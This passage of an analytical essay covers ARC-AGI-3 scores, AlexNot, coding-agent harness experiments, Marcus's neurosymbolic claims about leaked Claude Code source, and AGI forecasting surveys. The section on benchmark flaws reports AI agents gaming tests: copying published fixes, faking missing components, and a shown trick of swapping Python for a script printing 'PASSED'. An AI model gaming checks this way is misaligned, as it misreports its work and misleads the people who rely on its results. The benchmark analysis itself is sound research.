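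The Provider Adapter uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it keeps the private reasoning from one turn to the next and summarises old material when the record grows too long. OpenAI had already tried these two settings with GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, where they raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to a sixth.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* treats the Standard score of 62.7% as the one to compare across companies, because every model gets the same minimal interface. With the Provider Adapter, a gap between two models' scores may come from their memory features. Chollet acknowledges this "potential parity issue" in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepts general-purpose settings if the tester reports them and their cost, but not a harness built for the benchmark.

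TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the second score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, which is still a huge gain in two months.

Neither harness contains a solver or any of the games' rules, so the extra 37 points came from better memory rather than added symbolic reasoning. Even at a reasoning effort of "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness gives a fairer comparison between models, but the adapter arguably gives a fairer comparison with people, who also remember why they made their last move.

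Other companies have since come close. By mid-November ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list omits the harness used for each score, so the order of the models is uncertain.

### Symbols in Astra's notes

Under the Standard harness, Astra invented a compact notation for its notes. In one game it planned its next moves as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each command identifies a coloured mechanism and the second is the length it should have. In another it recorded the turn, the player's coordinates, whether the player was carrying anything, and which way the player was facing. These notes do much of what Marcus wanted from a cognitive model.

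Nobody gave Astra this language, so it is evidence that a neural network can learn to use symbols where they help. It also supports part of the symbolic camp's case, since Astra did better with an explicit record of objects and rules than earlier models did with vague descriptions. But Astra also differed from those models in other ways, and ARC Prize did not test how well it does when it has to write its notes in ordinary prose.

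With access to a computer, Astra also wrote programs to help it play. In a maze with guards, it wrote one to find routes, then one for combat and one for moving patrols, and used a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened. This is also program synthesis, but the system writes its own tools for each game instead of searching through operations that a researcher chose.

Results so far from the 2026 contest for small, open systems suggest the same. ARC Prize awarded first place at the June milestone to Tufa Labs, whose entry has a 27-billion-parameter model play by writing and running Python. The team found that hand-made tools hurt the model's performance and that letting it improvise worked better. The second- and third-place entries used a model that simply chose its next action, so running code helped but was not essential for a high rank. ARC Prize planned to announce the final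 results on 4 December 2026.

### AlexNot

In December 2026 a purely symbolic program called AlexNot achieved a surprisingly good score for very little money. It contains no neural network. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, explain that it looks for the program that best compresses a task's examples. In rough terms, it tries to minimise:

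length of the program + amount of correction its outputs need

In the made-up task, the best program is "let cells fall", which is short and needs no corrections. A program that lists every output cell also needs no corrections but is very long, while "do nothing" is short but gets many cells wrong. AlexNot repeatedly alters its most promising programs, using hand-written pattern-matchers for simple concepts to guide which changes it tries.

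Case and Danger report that AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 tasks in ARC-AGI-2's public set, or 13.33%. Each task took 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and cost about $0.000035. NVARC cost $0.20 per task, more than 5,000 times as much. Case and Danger describe AlexNot's score as on a par with the top three entries from 2025, the third of which got 12.64%. But those entries ran on the private set, whereas AlexNot's designers could look at the public tasks while they worked. With only 120 tasks, the score also has a standard error of about three percentage points.

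Combining AlexNot with NVARC gave 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard, according to the designers. IntuitionLabs lists a score of 27.64% for NVARC, which probably comes from the live leaderboard. If so, AlexNot added about 4 points. Comparing the combined score with NVARC's 24.03% on the private set would exaggerate the gain to 7.5 points. The symbolic program evidently solved some tasks that the network missed, as the earlier comparison of program-writing and direct prediction suggests.

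Neural systems can also be small. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a 75-million-parameter transformer trained only on ARC puzzles, with no internet text. Training it and producing its answers took just over four hours on one graphics processor. It solved about 76% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks and about 17% of ARC-AGI-2, slightly more than AlexNot. Its designers built the two-dimensional layout of the grids into the network, so it and AlexNot both owe much of their efficiency to people who knew what the puzzles looked like. AlexNot costs less per task than GPT-6.2, but GPT-6.2 solves about seven times as large a share of ARC-AGI-2.

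Case and Danger's result shows that explicit rules can solve some unfamiliar puzzles with almost no computing power, and that a hybrid system can still benefit from them when computing power is limited. Case and Danger do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI, and the best scores overall have come from large neural models.

### Efficiency and general intelligence

Astra learned the games from little experience. On 96% of levels, Astra with the Provider Adapter needed fewer actions than the median person who completed the level, and on average it needed 51.7% fewer. ARC Prize had expected people to remain ahead of AI in this kind of efficiency.

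People still complete the games for far less money than Astra. ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed. The semi-private set had 55 games when ARC Prize tested an earlier model in June. If it had the same number in September, Astra's cheapest near-perfect runs cost more than $300 per game, at least 17 times what a tester received for completing one. These figures exclude the cost of training, and Chollet's definition counts the knowledge Astra gained in training against it.

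Some of a model's knowledge may be specific to the type of game being tested. Guanghan Ning, who runs a private set of interactive puzzles called Witness, found that Claude Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 much less there than on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits training on similar games, but his test cannot confirm it, and nobody outside Anthropic knows what was in the training data. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the results do not rule out a broader gain in reasoning.

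ARC Prize does not regard a perfect score as proof of general AI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and a player can usually learn what an action does by trying it. A manager who reorganises a department cannot reset it and try again, and may never learn whether another plan would have worked.

The speed of the change is the most useful result for forecasting. Systems took five years to pass 75% on ARC-AGI-1, at most 15 months on ARC-AGI-2, and less than six months on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter. ARC-AGI-3 requires systems to explore an unfamiliar environment. Scores on it were below 1% in the spring of 2026, and a model from an established developer passed 75% that September. Failure on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the missing ability is many years away, even when people find the same tasks easy.

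## What deployed coding agents and tool use show

Coding agents combine a language model with ordinary software to do paid work, so they test the combination outside puzzles and contests. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding agents and defines an agent as a model plus a harness. In these systems, the harness reads files, runs commands and ends a session that exceeds its budget.

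### One cycle of a coding agent

Suppose a calendar program rejects 29 February 2000. Its code treats a year as a leap year if it is divisible by 4 but not by 100, which leaves out the exception for years divisible by 400. A user asks an agent to fix the problem, and the work might go like this:

| Step | What happens | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The harness puts the request and a list of available tools into a prompt. | Symbolic |
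| 2 | The model asks for a search for the word "leap". | Neural |
| 3 | The harness checks that it allows this command, runs the search and adds the results to the conversation. | Symbolic |
| 4 | The model writes an edit that removes "but not by 100", and asks to run the tests. | Neural |
| 5 | The harness makes the edit. The test program reports that 1900 now counts as a leap year and should not. | Symbolic |
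| 6 | The model writes a new rule: divisible by 400, or by 4 but not by 100. | Neural |
| 7 | The harness runs the tests again, and they pass. | Symbolic |
| 8 | The model writes a summary and asks for no more tools, so the harness stops. | Both |

The test program gives the model an exact result that doesn't depend on the model's judgement, but only for the years the tests cover. The model decides what to search for, when to run the tests and when the work is finished.

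*Inside Claude Code*, a technical reading of the source of Anthropic's coding agent, describes the same loop, which repeats until the model stops requesting tools or reaches a limit. But the neural and symbolic steps are less clearly divided than in the table. When a conversation grows too long, a second, smaller model summarises it. The developer Blake Crosley reports in *claude code source leak* that in automatic mode another model classifies each tool call, so part of the permission check is neural too.

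### Marcus's claim about the leaked source

These details are public because a routine update to Claude Code on 31 March 2026 mistakenly included an internal debugging file that exposed its source code, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026).

In April, Marcus cited the leak as proof that Claude Code is neurosymbolic. He pointed to print.ts, a file he described as a 3,167-line "kernel" at the centre of the system, with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. He said it was largely one big IF-THEN conditional inside a deterministic loop, a structure that AI pioneers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky would have recognised at once. He argued that Anthropic wrote it this way because language models are too erratic for pattern matching that has to be correct.

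He called this a "massive vindication" of what he had said for 25 years, and argued that "Claude Code isn't better because of scaling. It's better because it is neurosymbolic." If he is right, spending on symbolic components could achieve more than spending the same amount on larger models, a conclusion he drew for investors.

Access to tools mattered. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How Claude Code is built* traces Claude Code to a small command-line program that used Claude to report what music an engineer was playing. The program spread rapidly within Anthropic once it could read and write files.

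### What print.ts does

The file print.ts mainly runs Claude Code without a person at the keyboard. Its name comes from the "--print" option, which other programs use to send Claude Code a task and receive the result. *Inside Claude Code* explains that the file reads incoming messages and handles each according to its type. For example, an "interrupt" message stops the current turn, and "set_model" switches models. Someone who types a request to Claude Code in a terminal normally uses a different part of the program. The loop that alternates between the model and its tools is in another file, query.ts, which has 1,729 lines.

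The 3,167 lines are all in one function in print.ts. Tech Trenches' *The Snake That Ate Itself* quotes a programmer's list of what the function contains, including usage limits, logging in to Amazon's cloud service, loading plugins and resuming interrupted turns. The list also includes "the agent run loop", which is probably the outer loop that receives messages and starts each turn.

*Claude Code Source Leak* (Vaughan, 2026) gives the 486 branch points as the file's cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly the number of separate paths through the code. Programmers use this measure to find code that is too tangled to test or change safely. It is not a count of reasoning rules either. Marcus himself called the symbolic part "a mess" in a footnote.

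MYCIN also consisted of IF-THEN rules, but those rules held its knowledge of bacteria and antibiotics and produced its conclusions. Nothing on the list for print.ts concerns how to find or fix a bug. That knowledge is in the model's weights, which the leak did not include. According to *Impact Assessment*, the leaked code shows how the program communicates with the model, not how the AI works. The code therefore cannot show how much of Claude Code's ability comes from scaling.

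Marcus could drop the word "kernel" and keep most of his argument, since query.ts is ordinary deterministic code as well. Better evidence for his argument comes from how agents find relevant code. Barbaste and colleagues found that none of the eleven agents searches code using embeddings, which are learned lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. They all rely instead on exact methods, such as matching text or file names. Developers of these systems are also moving rules of behaviour from the prompt, where a model may ignore them, to settings that the harness applies. But Crosley found that in the leaked source, the coordination between several copies of the agent consists entirely of instructions in the prompt.

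### Whether every model with tools counts

Some readers of Marcus's post objected that his standard for calling a system neurosymbolic was too low. If ordinary code around a language model is enough, then ChatGPT has always been neurosymbolic, since a conventional program checks the user's password. Every AI product would meet that standard, and no one could dispute the claim that general AI needs a neurosymbolic system.

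A password check is easy to exclude from neurosymbolic AI because it contributes nothing to the answer, but a Python interpreter that adds up a column of figures does contribute. Marcus lists ChatGPT's code interpreter among his examples for this reason. It is reasonable to count only symbolic tools that contribute to the answer, but this definition still covers almost every coding agent, and supporters of scaling can accept that computers are good at arithmetic.

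Marcus replied to critics that he was not advocating symbolic AI by itself, and that he had taken years of abuse for saying deep learning was not enough. His earlier writing supports the first claim. In his 2018 paper *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, he argued that researchers should keep using deep learning but combine it with other techniques. He recommended hybrids again in his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, although its title also suggested that progress from scaling was about to stall.

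Claude Code fits the 2018 position well, but it supports the 2022 title much less because the models inside coding agents have kept improving. The 2026 claim is stronger than either because it is about which component made Claude Code better. Settling that claim requires an experiment, not just agreement on a definition.

### Swapping the harness and swapping the model

Researchers can separate the model's contribution from the harness's by changing one while keeping the other fixed. Suppose model A solves 40 of 100 tasks in one harness and 44 in another, while model B solves 70 and 73 in the same two harnesses. Changing the harness adds three or four solved tasks, and changing the model adds about thirty. Researchers also need to repeat some runs with nothing changed, because an agent rarely solves exactly the same tasks twice.

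Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran this experiment with seven models and three harnesses. Mini-SWE-agent is the thinnest. Its core is about 100 lines of Python, and its only tool is a command line. Claude Code and OpenCode are full products with many tools and long built-in instructions. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from public software projects, where hidden tests decide whether a repair works. The table shows how many of the 45 hardest tasks four of the models solved, averaged over one to three runs:

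| Model | Claude Code | Mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 10.5 | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| HY4-Preview | 23.5 | 25.0 | 22.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.5 | 20.5 | 27.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |

Within each harness, the best and worst models are 51 to 60 percentage points apart. The largest gap between harnesses for a single model is 14 points. Anthropic's model did no better on these tasks in Anthropic's harness than in the 100-line harness.

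In the median comparison, swapping the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the same harness, while swapping the model changed 26%. Four of the models also attempted a larger set of 445 tasks, on which Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points. The clearest exception was Qwen3.8-27B, which did eight or nine points worse in OpenCode, probably because OpenCode did not ask the model to continue when a length limit cut off its reply.

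The harness often affected cost more than it affected the number of tasks solved. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. With one model, GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, with no detectable gain in tasks solved.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a second experiment, which ran three models in three harnesses on a different set of 642 tasks. The gap between the best and worst harnesses was 0.9 points for one model, 1.7 for another and 7.5 for the third, Inkling. The choice of model explained 2.7% of the variation in outcomes, and the choice of harness explained 0.3%. Both figures are small because most of the variation came from the tasks and from chance, and because every combination solved at least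 84% of the tasks.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that Claude Code is better because of its elaborate symbolic code. Newer versions of a harness also seem to add little. Liu and Han cite a study by Oussama Ben Sghaier and colleagues in which 35 successive releases of one harness, all run with the same model, brought no significant improvement, while token use nearly doubled.

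### Studies with larger harness effects

Other comparisons have found much larger differences. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% on a small version of SWE-bench Verified with SWE-agent, a harness built for coding, and 34% with a general-purpose one. With the same change, GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%. By contrast, six leading models in one standard harness were only 4.9 points apart on another benchmark. When scores are that close, changing the harness can easily reverse the models' order.

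How well a harness fits the task probably explains much of this. In a study that Liu and Han describe, one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. A poor connection can therefore ruin a good model's performance, but this is little evidence about the value of symbolic reasoning. Fewer tools can work better. One company's agent went from 80% to 100% on its tasks when its developers cut its tools from 15 to two. Better memory can also help without any added logic, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

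Small samples account for some of the disagreement. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, tested two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. According to Liu and Han, the harnesses were between 0 and 8 points apart for the same model, and only the largest difference was clearly more than zero. But Vats and Golev found that each harness tended to fail in its own way with both models. OpenCode, for example, tended to get stuck in idle loops until time ran out.

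*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar problem on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Changing the harness moved GPT-4o's score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparison used only 15 tasks, so this is a difference of four tasks, and chance alone could account for about two.

### Flaws in the coding benchmarks

Hidden tests are precise, but they can be wrong. Dan and colleagues reviewed the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro and had to repair or remove 480. In one, the agent had to list the applications on a Mac. The instructions implied that an app with no readable name should appear as "Sample.app", but the test accepted only "Sample", so agents that followed the instructions failed.

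Agents could pass other tasks without solving them. One model copied published solutions from a website on 351 tasks, and only 237 of its successes remained when the researchers blocked the site. Some agents that could not download a missing software component made a fake one. The researchers also showed that an agent could earn full marks by replacing Python with a script that printed "PASSED", without editing any of the program's source code.

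Such flaws can distort a comparison of harnesses, because a harness with web access may score higher by letting the model look up the answer. Liu and Han discarded their early runs after finding that DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the published fix in 71% of their attempts. They then cut off internet access, but a model may still reproduce a fix from its training data.

Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of tasks on the repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro, so the test is no longer much use for finding out which harness suits the best models. It can still distinguish between weaker models.

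### Removing the tools

Swapping harnesses does not test whether a model needs symbolic tools, because every harness provides some. Mini-SWE-agent is only 100 lines long, but its command line gives the model access to compilers, test programs and a Python interpreter. Its success shows that the symbolic part can be simple and general.

Liu and Han removed individual tools from Claude Code. Claude Opus 5 had solved 35 or 36 of the 45 hardest tasks in unmodified runs. It came within one task of this when they removed the command line, which agents normally use to run tests, and when they removed the file-editing tools instead. The model could evidently write many correct repairs without testing and revising them. However, with only 45 tasks, the experiment would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time, and the model always kept some tools.

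Symbolic programs may also have contributed during training. Marra and colleagues note that solvers and proof checkers provide training signals for current models as well as serving as tools. A model that has practised on thousands of programming problems, with a computer checking every attempt, may need fewer checks later. Researchers who measured contributions by swapping harnesses would credit that whole improvement to the model.

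### Tools a model chooses and rules it cannot avoid

Suppose a company asks an agent how many of its 2,000 invoices are overdue. The model can write a short program to count them, or read through the list and estimate. If it writes the program, Python will run the count exactly as written, but the model may have told it to count the wrong thing, for example by using the date of issue instead of the due date.

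A harness can take some of these choices away from the model. *On the Maintenance and Co-evolution of Agent Plugins* (2026) describes hooks, commands that Claude Code runs automatically at fixed points. A hook might check the code for common faults every time the agent saves a file, whether or not the model initiates the check. AlphaProof's search goes further by sending every proof step to Lean and dropping any that Lean rejects.

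Symbolic structure can also be part of how a system arrives at an answer, like the addition rule in DeepProbLog. The theoretical argument about variables and reliable reasoning was originally made for this stronger form of neurosymbolic AI. It offers guarantees that optional tools do not, provided that the network gives the symbols their intended meanings. Marra and colleagues consider determining when guarantees for a system's separate parts extend to the whole an open problem.

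Claude Code is mostly an example of a language model choosing to use tools. Its success is good evidence that language models benefit from exact software, but it barely supports the claim that they need logic built into their reasoning. Compilers, text search and automated tests have existed for decades, so needing them is no reason to expect general AI to take longer.

Marcus expects much more to be necessary, including better world models, reasoning about time and space, and the ability to derive structured representations from raw data. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, he says he thinks these will take at least a decade. Coding agents hardly test the last of these, because a software project already consists of files, names and formal rules. An agent that managed a building site would first have to use photographs, conversations and incomplete records to work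 out what was there and what had changed.

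## What researchers say in surveys and where they invest

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, received 475 responses to a survey for its report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). Two thirds of the respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students.

### The AAAI survey

People who doubt scaling often quote the answers to three of its questions:

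- How likely is it that scaling up current AI approaches will produce AGI? According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".
- Will neural networks alone be enough to match or surpass human intelligence? The vast majority said no, as Scientific American reported. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) puts the share at 84%.
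- What is "the minimal percentage of symbolic AI techniques required for reaching human-level reasoning"? Of those who answered, 61.8% put it at 50% or more.

The 76% and the 84% measure different beliefs. LeCun, for example, doubts that scaling will suffice but expects a neural network alone to succeed.

The 475 respondents chose which themes to answer, so the 76% probably comes from the smaller group who chose AGI, although TechSpot describes it as a share of all 475. Slightly over 55% of respondents, about 260 people, answered the questions on reasoning, and 31%, about 150, answered those on robots and other embodied AI. The 61.8% therefore represents about 160 people, a third of all respondents. Of those who answered on reasoning, 79% called it relevant to their own research, so they know the subject well but are also more likely than most to think it matters.

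The result on symbolic techniques is weaker than it sounds. Respondents apparently chose from fixed steps, since 38.2% answered 25% or less, the other 61.8% answered 50% or more, and nobody answered in between. Only 24.8% answered 75% or more, so the remaining 37% must have picked exactly 50%, the natural choice for anyone who thinks both parts matter but has no figure in mind. The meaning of "half symbolic" is also unclear. A coding agent might already qualify by lines of code because of its harness, but almost all of its computation happens in the model.

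Only 23.7% of the same group thought a process must use a formal system and a solver to count as reasoning, and 37.4% thought it must guarantee correctness. Bessiere, Hoos and Kambhampati, who chaired the chapter on reasoning, have all worked on symbolic solvers or planners. They took these low figures as a sign that the field should better communicate the successes of formal methods.

The AAAI panel worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, as the first models trained to reason at length were appearing. Respondents may have differed on whether such models counted as "current approaches". According to The Decoder's summary, the panel's list of shortcomings includes long-term planning, continual learning, lasting memory of events and causal reasoning. Symbolic methods might help with planning and causal reasoning, but the list gives no reason to prefer them to other new ideas.

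### Surveys that ask for a date

Answering "very unlikely" to the AAAI question about scaling doesn't imply a date for AGI, since the missing idea could come soon or take decades. Tech Brew (2025) describes a survey that asked researchers whether AI research would inevitably lead to AGI, without specifying how or when. In that survey, 51% thought it would and 24% disagreed.

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 about when they expect advanced AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which asked respondents to assume that science continues without disruption. That assumption allows for new ideas, so the forecasts combine expected progress from scaling with expected progress from new ideas.

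AI Impacts ran the latest round of its researcher survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the results, the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake. They estimated the year in which the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 50%. AI Impacts defines this as machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The estimate was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round.

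When asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, respondents gave a date of 2098. The two answers are hard to reconcile, because machines that do every task better and more cheaply could also do every task in every occupation. Portfolio reports that the survey team could not fully explain the 56-year gap. If a change of wording can move the answer by half a century, a five-year shift between survey rounds is not very informative.

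The sample also has biases. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts collected its addresses. Those researchers know the newest systems best, and many have a financial interest in them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that expert surveys in general can be biased because people who choose to work on AI may be unusually optimistic about it.

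### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions the same panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy (Tetlock and Karger, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). It also questions superforecasters, people who have done unusually well at predicting other events.

Its definition of AGI requires a system that is on sale and outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system may cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The event panelists forecast was more than half of the panel agreeing that such a system exists.

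According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert in April and May 2026 gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance before 2100, and their median year on the same assumption was 2047.

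People often quote 2050 without its condition. Multiplying each conditional chance by 80% gives a rough overall forecast:

- By 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- By 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- By 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

The overall chance therefore reaches 50% in the late 2050s. This is an approximation, because the medians of two separate questions may not describe any one person's view.

The dates from the surveys probably vary more than the researchers' opinions do. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports an earlier date from an open forecasting survey, which attracts people who follow such predictions closely. The last row of the table comes from a poll by the news outlet Cybernews.

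| Survey | Event | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can take over every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 forecasts | AI is better than people at every cognitive task | 2030 |
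| Cybernews, October 2026 | AI matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | In 3 to 5 years |

### A survey that asked both questions

Cybernews put both questions to the same people. It surveyed 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, all of whom had published or contributed to papers on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the results, gives these answers:

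| When will AGI arrive? | Share | Does it need a fundamental breakthrough? | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| It already exists | 22.3% | Yes | 52.4% |
| Within two years | 24.3% | Current methods might be enough | 26.2% |
| In three to five years | 19.4% | Current methods are enough | 19.4% |
| Never | 3.9% | | |

Some respondents must expect AGI soon and also think it needs a breakthrough. The percentages correspond to 68 of 103 people who thought AGI existed or would arrive within five years, and 54 who thought a breakthrough was necessary, so at least 19 gave both answers. Some of the 19 might have said that AGI already exists, which would be a strange combination. But if nobody who said so also thought a breakthrough was necessary, at least 19 people expect both the breakthrough and AGI within five years.

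This is direct evidence that researchers can doubt current methods without predicting a late date. It does not show whether the doubters gave later dates on average, which would require comparing their dates with those of the other respondents. With 103 respondents, the 52.4% figure has a standard error of about five percentage points. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* adds that 69.6% thought superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human experts, would need a breakthrough. More respondents therefore expected current methods to be enough to match humans than to surpass them.

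The 52.4% and AAAI's 76% come from surveys with different respondents and questions, so comparing them doesn't show that confidence in current methods grew between the two, though it may have. The Forecasting Research Institute came close to asking both questions in its 2026 survey, which covered the factors that would enable or block AGI by 2040.

### Five researchers on what is missing

Yann LeCun believes the missing idea is a better way for neural networks to learn a world model. A network that predicts a video of a falling glass pixel by pixel wastes effort on the position of every splinter, which nobody can predict. LeCun wants it to predict a compressed description instead, such as that the glass will break. An agent could then plan by testing actions in its model before taking them. In October 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade, and could take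 much longer.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, also wants a new idea. He told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling, and that the field was returning to an age of research, with much bigger computers. His main reason is that models generalise far worse than people. He compared them to a student who becomes superb at competitive programming after 10,000 hours of practice but has a worse career than a student who does well after only 100 hours. He expected a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years but did not say how he hopes to build it.

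Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, takes a middle position. In December 2025 he said that developers must push scaling as far as it will go, because it will be at least a key part of AGI and might be all of it, but he suspected that one or two more breakthroughs would be needed. In January 2026 he put the chance of AGI by the end of the decade at about 50%. He has named continual learning, better memory and long-term planning among the missing abilities. He is not opposed to symbolic components, since DeepMind built AlphaGo and AlphaProof, which use them, but he does not present them as what AI lacks.

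Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks nothing fundamental is missing. He traces this view to a 2017 document in which he argued that computing power, data, training time and an objective that scales matter far more than clever techniques. He told Patel in February 2026 that reinforcement learning was now showing the same steady gains as earlier training on text. He also argued that models might not need continual learning, because broad training and a long working memory could make up for its absence. He put the chance of what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center" at 90% within ten years, and thought it could well arrive in one to three.

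Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, holds a view close to Amodei's. In October 2025 he said that superintelligence might be less than a decade away, and that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. He expected to get there with better algorithms and far more computing power per problem. The plan does not involve waiting for an advance comparable to the transformer. An automated researcher could also look for any idea that turned out to be missing.

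None of the five considers the lack of symbols the main obstacle, although most respondents to AAAI's question on reasoning wanted a system that was at least half symbolic. These views may conflict less than they seem to, because all of the companies let their models run code, and a researcher who takes that for granted has no reason to list it as missing.

All five also have a stake in the answer. Amodei and Pachocki need investors to pay for larger models, while LeCun and Sutskever need investors to believe that larger models will not be enough. Hassabis's doubts slightly undercut his company's interest in selling scaled-up models, but they also justify its large research laboratory. Academics have a stake too, since most cannot afford to train the largest models and have new ideas to offer instead. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who contributed to the AAAI report, called the vast investment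 in scaling "misplaced", according to TechSpot.

### Investment in alternatives

Several new companies bet on something other than a larger language model:

| Company | Approach | Known funding |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (Sutskever) | Undisclosed | $3 billion by April 2025 |
| AMI Labs (LeCun) | World models | $1.03 billion in March 2026 |
| Harmonic | Neural networks that write proofs for Lean to check | $295 million by November 2025 |
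| Symbolica | Models with explicit logical structure | $33 million by April 2024 |
| Ndea (François Chollet and Mike Knoop) | Program synthesis guided by neural networks | Undisclosed |

Sutskever's and LeCun's companies have together raised about twelve times as much as Harmonic and Symbolica combined. At least among these companies, investors in alternatives to scaling have therefore put much more money into undisclosed or neural ideas than into symbolic ones. Much of the difference probably reflects the founders' reputations. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence raised money without a product or a published method, so its investors can hardly have compared its approach with the others.

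Spending on scaling is far larger. LeCun's former employer, Meta, spent about $72 billion on capital projects in 2025, mostly data centres and the equipment in them. That is about 70 times AMI Labs' $1.03 billion. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years.

These ratios do not measure how likely investors think each approach is to succeed. A small team can test a new idea on modest hardware, whereas scaling is expensive by definition. Investors can also back an idea that will probably fail, because a start-up with a 10% chance of returning thirty times the money, and otherwise nothing, still returns three times the money on average.

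Spending on data centres is only partly a bet on general AI. Meta uses its data centres to select posts and advertisements, and other companies rent theirs out. LeCun's world models would run on the same chips as language models. Some of the spending may be a mistake. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some forecasters attribute the high valuations and rapid construction to a bubble, while others expect AI agents to bring in enough revenue to justify them. A company could build a data centre for that revenue alone, even if it believed, like LeCun, that language models will never become general AI.

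## The historical record of ideas, compute and predictions

Companies building ever larger data centres are betting that computing power will keep driving progress. The record since 2012 gives some idea of how much past progress came from computing power and how much from better methods. Sceptics and optimists also made public predictions during those years, and the deadlines for several have now passed.

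### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. If last year's methods needed 100 units and this year's need 25, the methods have improved fourfold. This measure lets researchers express the value of a new method as an equivalent amount of extra hardware.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied this measure to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They added terms to the Chinchilla scaling law that make each parameter and each token of data count for more every year. In their preferred fit, the computing power needed halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a gain of about 2.7 times a year (1.8 to 6.3 times).

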